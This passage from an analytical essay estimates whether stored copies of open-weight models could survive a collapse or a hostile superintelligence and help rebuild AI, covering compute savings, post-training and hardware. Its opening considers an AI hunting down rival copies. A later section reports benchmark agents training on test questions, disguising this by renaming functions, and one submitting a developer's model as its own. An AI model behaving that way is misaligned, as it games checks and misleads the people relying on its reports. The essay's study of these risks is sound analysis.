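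These limits protect a disk from discovery more than from destruction. An AI willing to burn down a city could destroy a disk there without knowing which house it was in. MIRI also worries that an AI's growing industry could make the Earth uninhabitable. That might eventually destroy most disks without any search, but nobody would be left to use them by then.

The AI could also stop people from making new copies and wait for many of the existing ones to decay. At a loss of 5 per cent a year, 500 offline copies would fall to one in about 121 years, and at 10 per cent, in about 59 years.

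The second premise is therefore fairly safe if governments are trying to destroy the copies, at least for popular models, but much less safe if a superintelligence is. An AI that could search every building, keep everyone under watch for decades or kill everyone could probably destroy all or nearly all of the copies, though an AI with that much control might have little reason to care about them.

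### Copies that survive but nobody can use

The strongest argument against the premise is that some copies could survive without leading to a rival. A stored copy leads to a rival only if someone finds it, knows what it is, and has the equipment and skill to run it. After a collapse severe enough to destroy the AI companies, each of those conditions could fail.

Suppose that 500 offline copies of a large model survive such a collapse. For each one, there is a 20 per cent chance that somebody who knows what it is can get to it, a 5 per cent chance that this person can find suitable hardware and electricity, and a 25 per cent chance that they can make it all work. The chance that any given disk ends up in use is:

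0.20 × 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0025

The chance that nobody uses any of the 500 is then 0.9975^500, or about 29 per cent, even if no disks are destroyed. If the destroyer eliminates nine in ten, the chance rises to 88 per cent. For an even chance that nobody uses a copy, it needs only about a 45 per cent chance of destroying each disk, compared with 99.86 per cent for an even chance of destroying them all. The three percentages are guesses, but any similar figures would make putting the model out of use far easier than destroying every copy.

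*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) argues that running and fine-tuning the largest open models takes so much computing power and expertise that the risk of misuse comes mainly from well-resourced groups. The safety organisation Concordia AI wrote the framework with Z.ai, which has an interest in presenting its own large models as hard to misuse. But K3 needs twenty or more graphics chips to run at a useful speed, which supports the same conclusion.

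Skilled people are also scarce. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to research that advances frontier AI. Improving a finished model takes similar skill, though running one is much easier. If a disaster killed 99 per cent of people at random, tens or hundreds of these researchers would be left, scattered around the world and probably occupied with finding food.

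The calculation overestimates the destroyer's chance of success in one respect, because it treats each disk as a separate attempt by a separate person. A single organised group with a working data centre would meet the last two conditions for every disk it could reach, and it would need only one disk, which it could copy in a few hours. To keep models out of use, a destroyer would have to prevent any such group from forming for as long as readable disks existed, while the disks' owners would not need to do anything.

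Small models are much harder to put out of use than large ones. A 7-billion-parameter model quantized to 4 bits runs on an ordinary laptop, which a solar panel may be enough to charge. Removal is most realistic for the few very large models that would be the best starting points for rebuilding AI.

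## What a stored copy saves someone rebuilding AI

The third premise is that a surviving copy saves its holder most of the work of rebuilding AI. Whether it does depends mainly on what the holder wants to rebuild. A stored copy of DeepSeek-V3 saves all the work of training an equally good model, but it may save about 1 per cent of the computation needed to match the largest closed models.

### Four ways to use a copy

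A stored copy counts as a seed only if someone uses its weights or output to build a more capable model. For example, a DeepSeek file that a hospital runs unchanged for ten years is not a seed.

| Use | What the holder does | What the copy contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Running it | Gives it tasks, perhaps through a scaffold | A finished model |
| Post-training it | Trains it on chosen examples, or rewards correct answers | Weights that need fairly small changes |
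| Continuing its pretraining, or enlarging it | Trains it on a great deal more text, sometimes after adding parameters | Weights that are a better start than random numbers |
| Using it as a teacher or programmer | Trains a different model, for which the copy writes examples or code | Text and labour, but no weights |

Running a copy doesn't make it a seed, but a holder who can't run it can't do much else with it either.

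### From DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek has published how much chip time it took to make a seed and to build on it. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the time that training DeepSeek-V3 took on Nvidia's H800 chips, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the extra time it took to turn V3's base model into the reasoning model R1. The last column of the table shows how long each stage would take on 100 H800s.

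| Stage | H800 hours | Time on 100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pretraining | 2,664,000 | 3 years |
| V3: training on longer texts | 119,000 | 50 days |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | 2 days |
| R1: trial model, R1-Zero | 101,000 | 42 days |
| R1: making training examples | 5,000 | 2 days |
| R1: final model | 41,000 | 17 days |

Training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, and R1 took another 147,000, or about 5 per cent more. A group with 100 chips would need about 3.2 years to train V3 from nothing, but with a stored copy of V3 it could go straight to the two months of work on R1. At DeepSeek's assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the group would save $5.6 million and pay $294,000.

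A hundred H800 chips wouldn't have enough memory for ordinary training, though. Training needs about 16 bytes per weight, because the software stores the corrections and several other numbers alongside the weights. For 671 billion weights that comes to 10.7 TB, and 100 H800s have 8 TB. The group would need about 135 chips, unless it kept part of the data in slower memory or trained only a small adapter. DeepSeek used 512 chips for R1.

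The extra training greatly improved the model's mathematics. On the 2024 AIME, an American competition for high-school students, R1-Zero's score rose from 15.6 per cent to 77.9 per cent during training, and the final R1 scored 79.8 per cent. Measuring from 15.6 per cent overstates the practical gain, because that is the raw base model's score. V3's ordinary chat version scored 39.2 per cent, though DeepSeek had already trained it on the output of an early R1 model.

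V3's training text runs up to July 2024, after that year's AIME, so it may have contained paraphrases of some of the answers. On the 2024 Chinese high-school olympiad, which took place after the cutoff, V3's chat version scored 43.2 per cent and R1 scored 78.8 per cent, so memorised answers can't explain most of the improvement.

Other abilities changed less. R1 answered 30.1 per cent of the obscure factual questions in a test called SimpleQA, up from V3's 24.9 per cent, and solved 49.2 per cent of a set of real software problems, up from 42.0 per cent. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software because checking each attempt took too long.

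### Why the base model mattered

R1-Zero learned without any worked solutions from people. For each question, the training software had the model write 16 answers and checked them automatically. It then scored each answer against the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and get a reward of 1, while the others get 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The software adjusts the weights to make answers like the right ones more likely. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that question.

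The method therefore needs a model that already succeeds sometimes. V3's base model did, and *DeepSeek-R1* attributes this to the large amount of mathematics and code in its pretraining text. A network with random weights would almost never produce a correct proof or program. R1-Zero's training used about 5.3 million answers (10,400 steps of 512 each), which would have been wasted on such a network.

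The chip-hours also understate the seed's share of the work, since neither total includes earlier experiments. DeepSeek first tried its methods for R1 on a 30-billion-parameter model, and it reused some of V3's unpublished post-training examples. An outside group with the V3 file would have had to find its own questions and go through its own trial and error, so it would probably have needed more than 147,000 chip-hours.

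### How the saving shrinks as the target grows

To compare a seed with a larger target, it helps to count arithmetic operations (FLOP) instead of chip-hours, since chips differ in speed. A common estimate is:

training FLOP = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Each weight takes part in about two operations when the network processes a token and about four more when the software works out how to correct it. Only active parameters count. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that it contains many small sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them. Of its 671 billion parameters, 37 billion are active for any one token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so:

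6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources used in AI, estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, about 150 times as much as V3, and calls it the largest known training run. It separately estimates that the run took 246 million hours on H100 chips and cost $490 million. On 100 chips, it would take about 280 years. Someone who started with V3 would save the first three years if all of V3's training counted towards the new model.

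Epoch AI warns that its figures for Grok 4 rest largely on vague public statements by xAI. Some closed models released since Grok 4 came out in July 2025 may have used more, but their developers haven't published the numbers.

The next table applies the same formula to several possible seeds. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 49 billion active parameters and Kimi K3 has 104 billion. The rows for these two models use an assumed 30 trillion training tokens, roughly the total for Kimi K2.5, so they are rough guesses.

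| Seed | Training FLOP | Share of Grok 4's |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 0.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 0.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 9 × 10²⁴ | about 2% |
| Kimi K3 | about 1.9 × 10²⁵ | about 4% |

The third premise is true if "rebuilding AI" means getting back to the level of the last good open model, but false if it means repeating the largest closed training runs. Any real project lies somewhere between the two, and how much the stored copy saves depends on how much the project adds to it.

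Moonshot made K2.5 by training K2's base model on another 15 trillion tokens, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). *Kimi K2* (2025) gives 15.5 trillion tokens for the original training, so K2's base model accounted for about half of the total. Cursor, which makes a coding program, then built its own model, Composer 2.5, on K2.5. Digital Applied (2026) reports that the open base accounted for a quarter of Composer 2.5's training computation and Cursor's own training for the rest. For R1, the share that came from its base model, V3, was 95 per cent.

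Computation is also an imperfect measure of ability. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) claims that V4 Pro, at its highest reasoning setting, matches the best closed models on many reasoning tests, although it probably used a small fraction of Grok 4's computation. If DeepSeek's tests are a fair guide, a rebuilder may need less than 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to match Grok 4, and an open model would take them a larger part of the way. It is much less clear what a model would need to threaten a superintelligence, which may be far beyond any of these models.

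How much time a stored copy saves also depends on the holder's chips. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a plan to pretrain a South Korean model with 688 billion parameters in about 70 days on 512 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, or about 860,000 chip-hours. If the chips reached 40 per cent of their rated speed at 16 bits, they would perform about 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations, a little less than V3's total. A group with such a cluster and its own training data could therefore replace a lost V3 in under three months. A group with only 16 of the chips would need about six years just to match A.X K2's planned pretraining.

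A stored copy is therefore most valuable to small groups. Most groups would be small after a disaster, but small groups would be the least able to add enough computation to build a model much better than the copy.

### Enlarging an old model or starting again

Someone with a lot of computing power could enlarge the stored model before training it further. In 2023 the South Korean company Upstage joined two overlapping portions of Mistral 7B's 32 layers into a 48-layer network and continued the pretraining. *KITE* (2026) instead gives the expanded model two sets of layers with the source model's dimensions, which share one input table and one output layer. The enlarged network starts with most of what the small one had learned, which a new network of the same size would have to learn from scratch.

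The advantage of starting from a stored copy may not last. In 2024 the Allen Institute for AI tested this on a small scale while developing OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. The researchers built one version from copied parts of a smaller, finished model that had been trained on 2 trillion tokens, and started another from random weights. The version started from random weights caught up after about 500 billion tokens and then moved ahead. One likely reason is that the version built from copied parts had to keep old design choices that the researchers would no longer have made.

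Both OLMoE versions were much smaller than V3, so the exact crossover point may be different for a model of V3's size. If the pattern holds, enlarging makes sense for a group that can do less training than the seed received. A group planning 150 times as much would probably lose little by starting from scratch.

Better methods also make an old stored copy less attractive as a starting point. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) compares two of DeepSeek's base models. V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, with 49 billion active. The newer V4.1 Flash has 552 billion, with at most 16 billion active, and needs about a third as much computation per training token, yet it performs about as well in DeepSeek's own tests. DeepSeek attributes part of the improvement to better selection of training text.

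A rebuilder who knew these methods might therefore do better to train a new, smaller model than to continue training V4 Pro. Someone who had lost the methods or had no suitable training text would need the old weights much more.

### Teaching or programming a new model

A stored copy can help build a new model even if the new model uses none of its weights. DeepSeek used R1's methods to produce about 805,000 training examples averaging 5,355 tokens each, or 4.3 billion tokens in total, and then fine-tuned several Qwen and Llama models on them. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on this text for three passes would take about 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the compute used to pretrain V3.

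The Qwen and Llama models needed only 4.3 billion tokens of further training because they had already been pretrained. That is about 0.03 per cent of V3's training text. A student model starting from random weights would need trillions of tokens.

A stored copy could write the training text that a rebuilder lacks. Generating a token takes about two operations per active weight, a third of what training on it takes, so V3 could in principle write as much text as it was trained on for about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Chips are used less efficiently for generating text than for training, so the work would take more chip time than that figure suggests. A rebuilder with no archive of human text might have to do it anyway. The new model would also inherit the copy's errors and gaps, unless people or programs could check the text.

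Some of this teaching happens by accident. *DeepSeek-R1* notes that the web pages used to train V3 included many answers written by OpenAI's models, although DeepSeek had not set out to collect them.

The copy might save more as a programmer, since rebuilding AI involves a great deal of software and possibly hardware. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* describes K3 designing a small chip, from its architecture to final verification, with free design software. Neurohive says that such design work normally takes a team of engineers months. In simulation, the chip produced more than 8,700 tokens per second. K3 can evidently do skilled engineering work, but nobody in a ruined economy could make the chip without a working factory, and at 4 square millimetres it is far smaller than the chips that trained K3.

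### What the weights leave out

Training text takes up much more space than the weights. At around 4 bytes per token, V3's 14.8 trillion tokens would fill about 60 TB, nearly ninety times as much as the published weights. Few people would store that much at home even if DeepSeek allowed it. According to Neurohive, Moonshot described how it collected K3's text but did not release it. Someone with a stored copy of the weights would need a new collection of comparable quality even to continue the pretraining.

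The file also omits the state of the optimiser, the program that adjusts the weights. A typical optimiser keeps two running averages for each weight, which determine how far that weight moves at each step. At 32 bits each, V3's averages would take up another 5.4 TB. Losing them matters little, because a new optimiser can start with small steps and build up its own averages, as happens whenever an outsider fine-tunes a model.

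Some files lack precision as well. Moonshot published K3 in a 4-bit format called MXFP4, according to SemiAnalysis. For the earlier K2 Thinking, Moonshot simulated the rounding during post-training so that it would do less harm to the quality of the model's answers (InfoQ, 2025). Anyone who trains such a model further would normally convert the weights back to 16 bits, but the conversion can't restore the lost digits. The further training can probably make up for most of the loss.

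The recipe is harder to replace, especially the knowledge of what goes wrong. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which documents a separate family of six open-source models, gives an example. When the developers applied their mathematics training to the smallest model, its answers lost nearly all their variety, so reinforcement learning had few differing answers to compare. They solved the problem by alternating between mathematics and coding. The final weights contain no trace of the failed attempt, and someone who repeated it might waste weeks of scarce computing time.

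The experiments needed to develop a model are expensive, and Epoch AI's figures for training computation leave them out because they cover only the final run. Epoch AI put OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development at about $5 billion in 2024 and projected $9 billion for 2025, compared with $490 million for Grok 4's final run. A stored copy contains the benefits of its developer's experiments, so it saves someone who only wants that model more than the cost of one run, though anyone who wants a better model will have to repeat many of the experiments.

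Published papers record some of the training method, but experienced people fill in the gaps. *DeepSeek-R1* lists 18 core contributors and well over a hundred others. Its contribution notes mention separate specialists in reward design, in stable training of mixture-of-experts models and in the software that kept the chips busy. One person could fine-tune a small model from a manual, but turning DeepSeek-V3 into R1 took a team that had just built V3.

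A few projects publish much more than weights. The Allen Institute for AI releases its training data, the proportions of each source in the mix, the results of its experiments and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. A rebuilder could use these to repeat the training, or to restart it from a checkpoint with different text. The OLMo models it released in late 2025 have at most 32 billion parameters, so they contain less knowledge than V3 or K3. A full OLMo archive could still be more useful than K3's weights to a group that doesn't yet know how to train models.

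### Companies already build on other developers' weights

Companies that have chips, engineers and a network routinely use existing open-weight models as starting points. According to news.baeke.info (2026), which summarises a Hugging Face report on open models, most American releases above 100 billion parameters are built on Chinese models. Hugging Face found that most popular new models of 2025 either came from China or were derived from a Chinese model. The American start-up Thinking Machines based every model offered in Tinker, its fine-tuning service, on open weights.

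These counts probably overstate how much improvement is happening. AMD and Nvidia published the most new open models in 2026, more than 200 each, to demonstrate their chips. Many of those are probably existing models in formats that suit the hardware, which makes them copies or derivatives but not seeds in the strict sense. Composer 2.5 is better evidence of improvement because Cursor put a large amount of its own training into it.

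American companies can also start from scratch. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) describes Trinity Large, a 400-billion-parameter model that the start-up Arcee AI began releasing in January 2026. Arcee pretrained the model itself. Companies that build on Chinese weights may therefore be choosing an available, cheaper route, and their choice doesn't show that they couldn't manage without it.

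### Machines that can run a copy

At 4 bits per weight, DeepSeek V4 Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters take up about 800 GB. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has 1,128 GB of fast memory, enough for the model and some working space. K3, at 1.56 TB, would need two such servers, which cost several hundred thousand dollars each. Lv reports that Moonshot tested K3 on the H200 and on other companies' chips, so a rebuilder would not depend entirely on Nvidia.

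Long conversations add little to the memory K3 needs. A model keeps a cache of intermediate results for the text it has read, and *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) calculates that K3's cache takes up 22.9 GiB (about 25 GB) per million tokens.

A holder without graphics chips could run either model slowly. For each token it writes, the computer has to read all the active weights from wherever it keeps them, so:

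tokens per second ≤ reading speed ÷ size of the active weights

At 4 bits per weight, V4 Pro's active weights take up about 24.5 GB and K3's about 52 GB. The table shows the limits for typical equipment.

| Where the weights are | Reading speed | V4 Pro | K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen H200 chips | 77 TB per second | 3,100 tokens per second | 1,500 tokens per second |
| A large server's ordinary memory | 500 GB per second | 20 tokens per second | 10 tokens per second |
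| A solid-state drive | 7 GB per second | One token every 3.5 seconds | One token every 7.4 seconds |
| A hard disk | 0.2 GB per second | One token every 2 minutes | One token every 4 minutes |

Actual speeds are lower, especially in the first row, because the chips spend much of their time waiting for one another. Moonshot's service produced about 62 tokens per second when K3 came out. A reasoning model may generate 20,000 tokens to answer a difficult question. K3 would need at least 35 minutes to do this when running from a server's ordinary memory, and about 41 hours from a solid-state drive.

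A patient person could get useful advice at either speed, but reinforcement learning would be far too slow. If R1-Zero's 5.3 million training answers averaged 5,000 tokens, a server generating one answer at a time at ten tokens per second would need about 84 years. Generating several answers at once would shorten that, but it would still take far longer than the 198 hours DeepSeek needed with 512 chips. Improving a seed therefore takes much more computing power than running one, and someone who finds equipment that can run a seed might still be unable to improve it.

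Electricity is less of an obstacle. Under Epoch AI's assumptions about servers and cooling, each chip draws about 1.3 kilowatts on average. Sixteen chips would need about 20 kilowatts, which a farm's diesel generator can supply. Repeating R1's added training on 100 chips would take about 130 kilowatts for two months, or 190 megawatt-hours, which a small hydroelectric plant could supply.

The right software has to survive too. The machine needs a program that runs the model, an operating system, and drivers that match its chips. An old version of the program may not work with a newer model. For example, K3 uses a method called Kimi Delta Attention in 69 of its 93 layers to relate each token to earlier ones, and a program from before Moonshot introduced that method would lack the code for it. A skilled programmer could write the missing code from the technical report, if the report had survived.

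Training a model further requires different programs from running it, and these depend even more on the hardware. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes post-training all the weights of the DeepSeek-V4 models on Huawei's Ascend machines, which cannot run the software that most developers write for Nvidia chips. Someone who saved only the Nvidia version of the training programs and later found Ascend chips would have to adapt those programs.

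All of this is easy to save in advance. The programs, drivers and manuals for one kind of machine take up perhaps a few tens of gigabytes, which would fit beside K3 on a two-terabyte disk. A program such as llama.cpp is especially suitable because it can run on ordinary processors and the owner can store its source code. Someone who saves only the weights may be unable to download the rest later, because the network may be gone.

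## How far further training and tools can raise an old model

The fourth premise is that someone with a stored copy can improve it enough offline to help rebuild AI. Later training can draw out an ability that the base model already has but rarely shows, or add one that it lacks. Drawing out an ability usually takes few resources, but adding one requires new information, which a group with no network may not have.

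A base model's capability ceiling is the best performance that any later training or scaffold can draw from it. Under this definition, the ceiling has no limit, because enough further pretraining amounts to building a new model. The ceiling matters for a small group because such a group can do only a small fraction of the original training.

### Drawing out an ability and adding one

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) tested four small base models on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The models averaged 8.5 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, largely because they failed to answer in the required format. When the researchers dropped the chat format and showed the models a few solved examples first, the average rose to 22.6 per cent. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, it rose from 12.8 to 31.5 per cent. The researchers had not changed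 any weights, so the models could already write many of those programs.

A model can't reliably supply a fact that is missing from its training text. If that text ends in 2024, the model will probably name the winner of a 2026 election given enough attempts, but it has no way to identify which of its answers is right.

Many useful abilities fall between these cases because they consist of long chains of steps. If a model gets each step right 80 per cent of the time, it completes a 50-step task about once in 70,000 attempts (0.8^50). If training raises that rate to 95 per cent, the model succeeds about once in 13 attempts (0.95^50). The training has only made the model more reliable at steps it could already do, but in practice the model has gained a new ability.

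### What each method needs

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to make the answers in a set of examples more likely, and a few good examples can improve the model a lot. In early 2025, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues at Stanford fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 worked answers, which took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. The model's score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 27 to 50 per cent. Ten people who each wrote 20 answers a day could produce 1,000 in a week, but the Stanford group took its answers from one of Google's reasoning models, which probably wrote longer and more careful solutions than volunteers working at that pace would.

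Reinforcement learning needs tasks that a program can check and, as with R1-Zero, a model that already succeeds sometimes. If the model succeeds with probability *p*, then for a group of 16 answers:

chance of at least one right answer = 1 − (1 − *p*)^16

If a model's success rate is 5 per cent, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts at a question succeeds is 56 per cent, so the model can learn from most questions. At a success rate of 0.01 per cent, the chance is 0.16 per cent, and nearly all the computing time is wasted. Developers can start with easier tasks and move to harder ones as the model improves. With enough chips, an isolated group could do the same in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the work. This would be much harder in biology or engineering, where checking an answer may require a laboratory.

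Developers can train a model on a stronger model's answers after discarding the bad ones. Several Qwen and Llama models were trained this way on answers from R1. This is often the quickest way to catch up, but an isolated group would have no stronger model to use. It could only use answers saved earlier, or use one stored model's answers to train another that was weaker in some subject.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using this method on its Claude models. It said they had collected more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. If the exchanges averaged 5,000 tokens, Moonshot's would total 17 billion tokens, about 0.1 per cent of the text used to pretrain its Kimi K2 model.

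That could still have helped a lot, given what the Stanford group achieved with 1,000 examples. But the number of exchanges doesn't show how much the models improved. If Anthropic is right, the recent progress of Chinese open models overstates what their developers could have done without a teacher model, and an isolated group should expect to improve its copy more slowly. The copy would keep whatever it had already learned from Claude.

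In a typical scaffold for programming, the model writes code, the software runs it and returns any error messages, and the model tries again. The software may also save notes between attempts or have a second copy of the model review the work. All of this works offline. Web search does not, but the group could partly replace it with a program that searches its own saved documents.

The group could also use more computation on each answer by having the model make several attempts. By the formula above, a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time has a 96 per cent chance of getting at least one right answer if it makes 64 attempts instead of 16, but somebody still has to recognise the right answer. If nobody can check the answers, the usual method is to take the most common one. This works well if the model is right 40 per cent of the time and its mistakes are scattered, but it makes things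 worse if the model also gives the same wrong answer 45 per cent of the time.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers can put these methods on a common scale by asking how much more training computation would have produced the same improvement. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, call this the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with computation *C* does as well with some enhancement as a model trained with a larger amount *C′* does without it, then:

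compute-equivalent gain = *C′* ÷ *C*

If a model with a calculator matches one trained with five times as much computation, the calculator has a gain of 5. The table shows some of the paper's estimates, which come from other researchers' published results.

| Enhancement | Gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
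| Asking the model to work step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| An agent scaffold called LATS | Over 10 on HumanEval | None | About 80 times |
| Having a trained checker pick the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning a small model on a larger one's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | About 2.5% | Unchanged |

Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed had gains above 5. They have little confidence in any single figure, and many of the figures are lower bounds. The gains are also task-specific. Training a model to follow instructions had a gain of over 3,900 on tests of that skill and none on many other language tests, so a large gain doesn't mean that the model is as good overall as one with that much more training.

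These figures are for models from 2023 and earlier. Developers have since built many of these enhancements into the models they publish. Kimi K3 already reasons step by step and uses tools, so someone with a stored copy can't get those gains again.

Multiplying the gains would also be a mistake, because two enhancements may fix the same weakness. Davidson and colleagues don't know what the combined gain would be. As a rough guide, a gain of 20 on every task would make DeepSeek-V3 equivalent to a model trained with 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about an eighth of Grok 4's estimated training compute. The real gap would be larger, because Grok 4's developers have used enhancements too.

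### Agents that train small models

A small group would be more likely to improve its copy if the copy could do much of the work itself. *PostTrainBench* measures something close to this. It gives an AI agent a small base model, one of seven tests, an H100 chip and ten hours to train the model for that test. The agent may choose any method but must not train on the test questions or submit a different model. The four base models have between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

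The overall score is a weighted average of the seven tests, with more weight on those where the developers' own post-training made little difference. The table compares results from March 2026, when Rank and colleagues published the benchmark, with later ones from *TrainExplorer* (2026), which introduces a scaffold for this kind of work. Of the three agents, only GLM-5.2 is open-weight.

| Who trained the base models | Average score |
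|---|---|
| Nobody | 7.5% |
| Nobody, but with solved examples in the prompt | 18.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | 23.2% |
| GLM-5.2 with an ordinary scaffold (November) | 31.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (November) | 36.2% |
| GLM-5.2 with the TrainExplorer scaffold (November) | 39.0% |
| The models' own developers | 51.1% |

Claude Opus 4.6 more than tripled the untrained score, but most of that improvement could have come from drawing out abilities the models already had. Solved examples alone raised the score to 18.1 per cent. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30 per cent fairly easily by teaching the models to follow instructions and format their answers. By November an open model had passed 30 per cent.

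The results behind these averages varied widely between tests. With the TrainExplorer scaffold, GLM-5.2 trained the small models to 92 per cent on a test of calling software functions, compared with 85 per cent for the developers' versions. On the 2025 AIME, the models it trained scored 11 per cent, compared with 29 per cent for the developers' versions. The developers also wanted their models to do well on every kind of task, while the agents trained a separate model for each test.

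The results for GLM-5.2 are encouraging for someone offline, because a stored copy could do this work without any company's permission. The TrainExplorer scaffold gives the agent a library distilled from more than 300 research papers, which would also fit easily on a disk. But agents on *PostTrainBench* have internet access and find much of their training data there. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 downloaded a large set of programming exercises and used it to train a small Gemma model, raising its HumanEval score from zero to 37 per cent. An isolated group would need to have saved such collections in advance.

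Agents are better at carrying out a training plan than at choosing one. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,338 runs on *PostTrainBench*. From one training attempt to the next, the agents changed the general method, the data source or the order of stages only 2.1 per cent of the time. Otherwise they corrected errors and adjusted settings.

Lim and colleagues then gave Claude Opus 4.6 a better scaffold, with a journal, a library of training advice and a second agent that reviewed its models. On three of the tests, it then closed 75 per cent of the gap to the developer's version, up from 49 per cent. The main agent followed all 22 of the reviewer's suggestions about details but none of its 21 suggestions to change strategy. When a person told it halfway through to switch strategy, the result was up to 17 points better than when it carried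 on by itself. A rebuilding project would therefore still benefit a good deal from experienced people.

Agents can also get better at training models. Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RSI-Prime*, fine-tuned the open model GLM-5.3 on records of 350 training experiments, each of which had closed more than half of the gap between a base model and its developer's version. They had GLM-5.3 itself judge the decisions in each record, and did not train it on the bad ones. Its score on six *PostTrainBench* tasks rose from 36.6 to 48.2 per cent. The judging needed no stronger model, which matters for a group that has none.

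A model can also become better at this task than the models it learned from. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) reports that a 35-billion-parameter model became competitive with GLM-5.2 at training small models, although it had learned from models weaker than GLM-5.2.

It would be a much bigger step for a model to improve itself this way. The agents on *PostTrainBench* were training models far smaller and weaker than themselves, and official versions of those models showed what was possible. Someone trying to improve K3 would have no better version to aim for and would need far more hardware.

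The holder would also have to check the results carefully. Rank and colleagues flagged 12 of Opus 4.6's 84 runs for training on test questions, some of which it had tried to disguise by renaming functions. After several failed attempts, Kimi K2.5 submitted the developer's finished model as its own work. Such tricks raise the score without improving the model, and a small group might not notice for some time.

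### Newer methods on an older large model

Llama 3.1 405B shows what later methods can do for a large model. Meta released it in July 2024, before any developer had published a method for training models to reason at length. Its chat version scored 51 per cent on the hardest part of GPQA and 23 per cent on the 2024 AIME.

In April 2025 Nvidia published a reasoning model made from it. The company pruned the network to 253 billion parameters, trained it further to recover the lost quality, fine-tuned it on answers from DeepSeek-R1, and then applied reinforcement learning on science questions. The result, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Ultra, scored 76 per cent on the same part of GPQA. The reinforcement learning took about 140,000 H100 hours, or 0.5 per cent of the 30.8 million that Meta used to train the original. Another version, Hermes 4 from the American company Nous Research, scored about 82 per cent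 on the 2024 AIME, although by then the answers had been online for more than a year.

These are large improvements for little extra computation, but Nvidia had R1's answers to train on. Fine-tuning on them brought its model close to R1, and reinforcement learning then took it past R1's 71.5 per cent on GPQA. A group with only Llama 3.1 and no saved answers would have had to start with reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero, and would probably have used more chip time and had more failed attempts.

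Cursor's own training made up three quarters of the computation behind Composer 2.5, so it was closer to a second pretraining than to ordinary post-training. Cursor also wanted a product good at programming, so Composer's success is weak evidence of how far the same effort would have raised the model's other abilities.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

In August 2025, before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous others could make it. Eric Wallace and colleagues at the company trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology and computer security. They used reinforcement learning in both areas, letting the model browse the web for biology tasks and practise on standard hacking exercises for security. Removing its refusals was comparatively easy because, as Casper and colleagues write, enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards.

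They compared the result with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with open models that included DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Kimi K2. Overall, the specially trained gpt-oss did worse in both areas than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its threshold for high risk. But on one test of practical biological knowledge, gpt-oss was only 1.2 percentage points behind OpenAI's best closed model, and the other open models scored about the same, according to Zhang (2026) in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*.

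According to Zhang, the study concluded that the release could add new biological risk. Wallace and colleagues make a weaker claim, that the model might slightly increase open models' biological capabilities but did not substantially advance them. OpenAI had a commercial interest in a result that allowed the release, though it published the method and comparisons for others to criticise.

This is some of the best evidence that further training can raise a model only so far, because the people who did it had expertise, equipment and a strong incentive to find dangerous abilities before anyone else did. They still could not raise gpt-oss above a closed model that had been out for less than four months. But they had limited time and used the methods of 2025, so the test doesn't show what somebody could get from the same file with the methods of 2028.

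### Judging a release by its pretraining

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI risk, thinks this is a basic problem with testing models before release. Testers can measure only the abilities that current methods draw out, but a published model stays in circulation while the methods improve. His example is Llama 3.1 405B. When it came out, nobody could have turned it into a reasoning model for the price of a small fine-tuning run. Seven months later, anyone with the Stanford group's 1,000 examples and enough chips could try.

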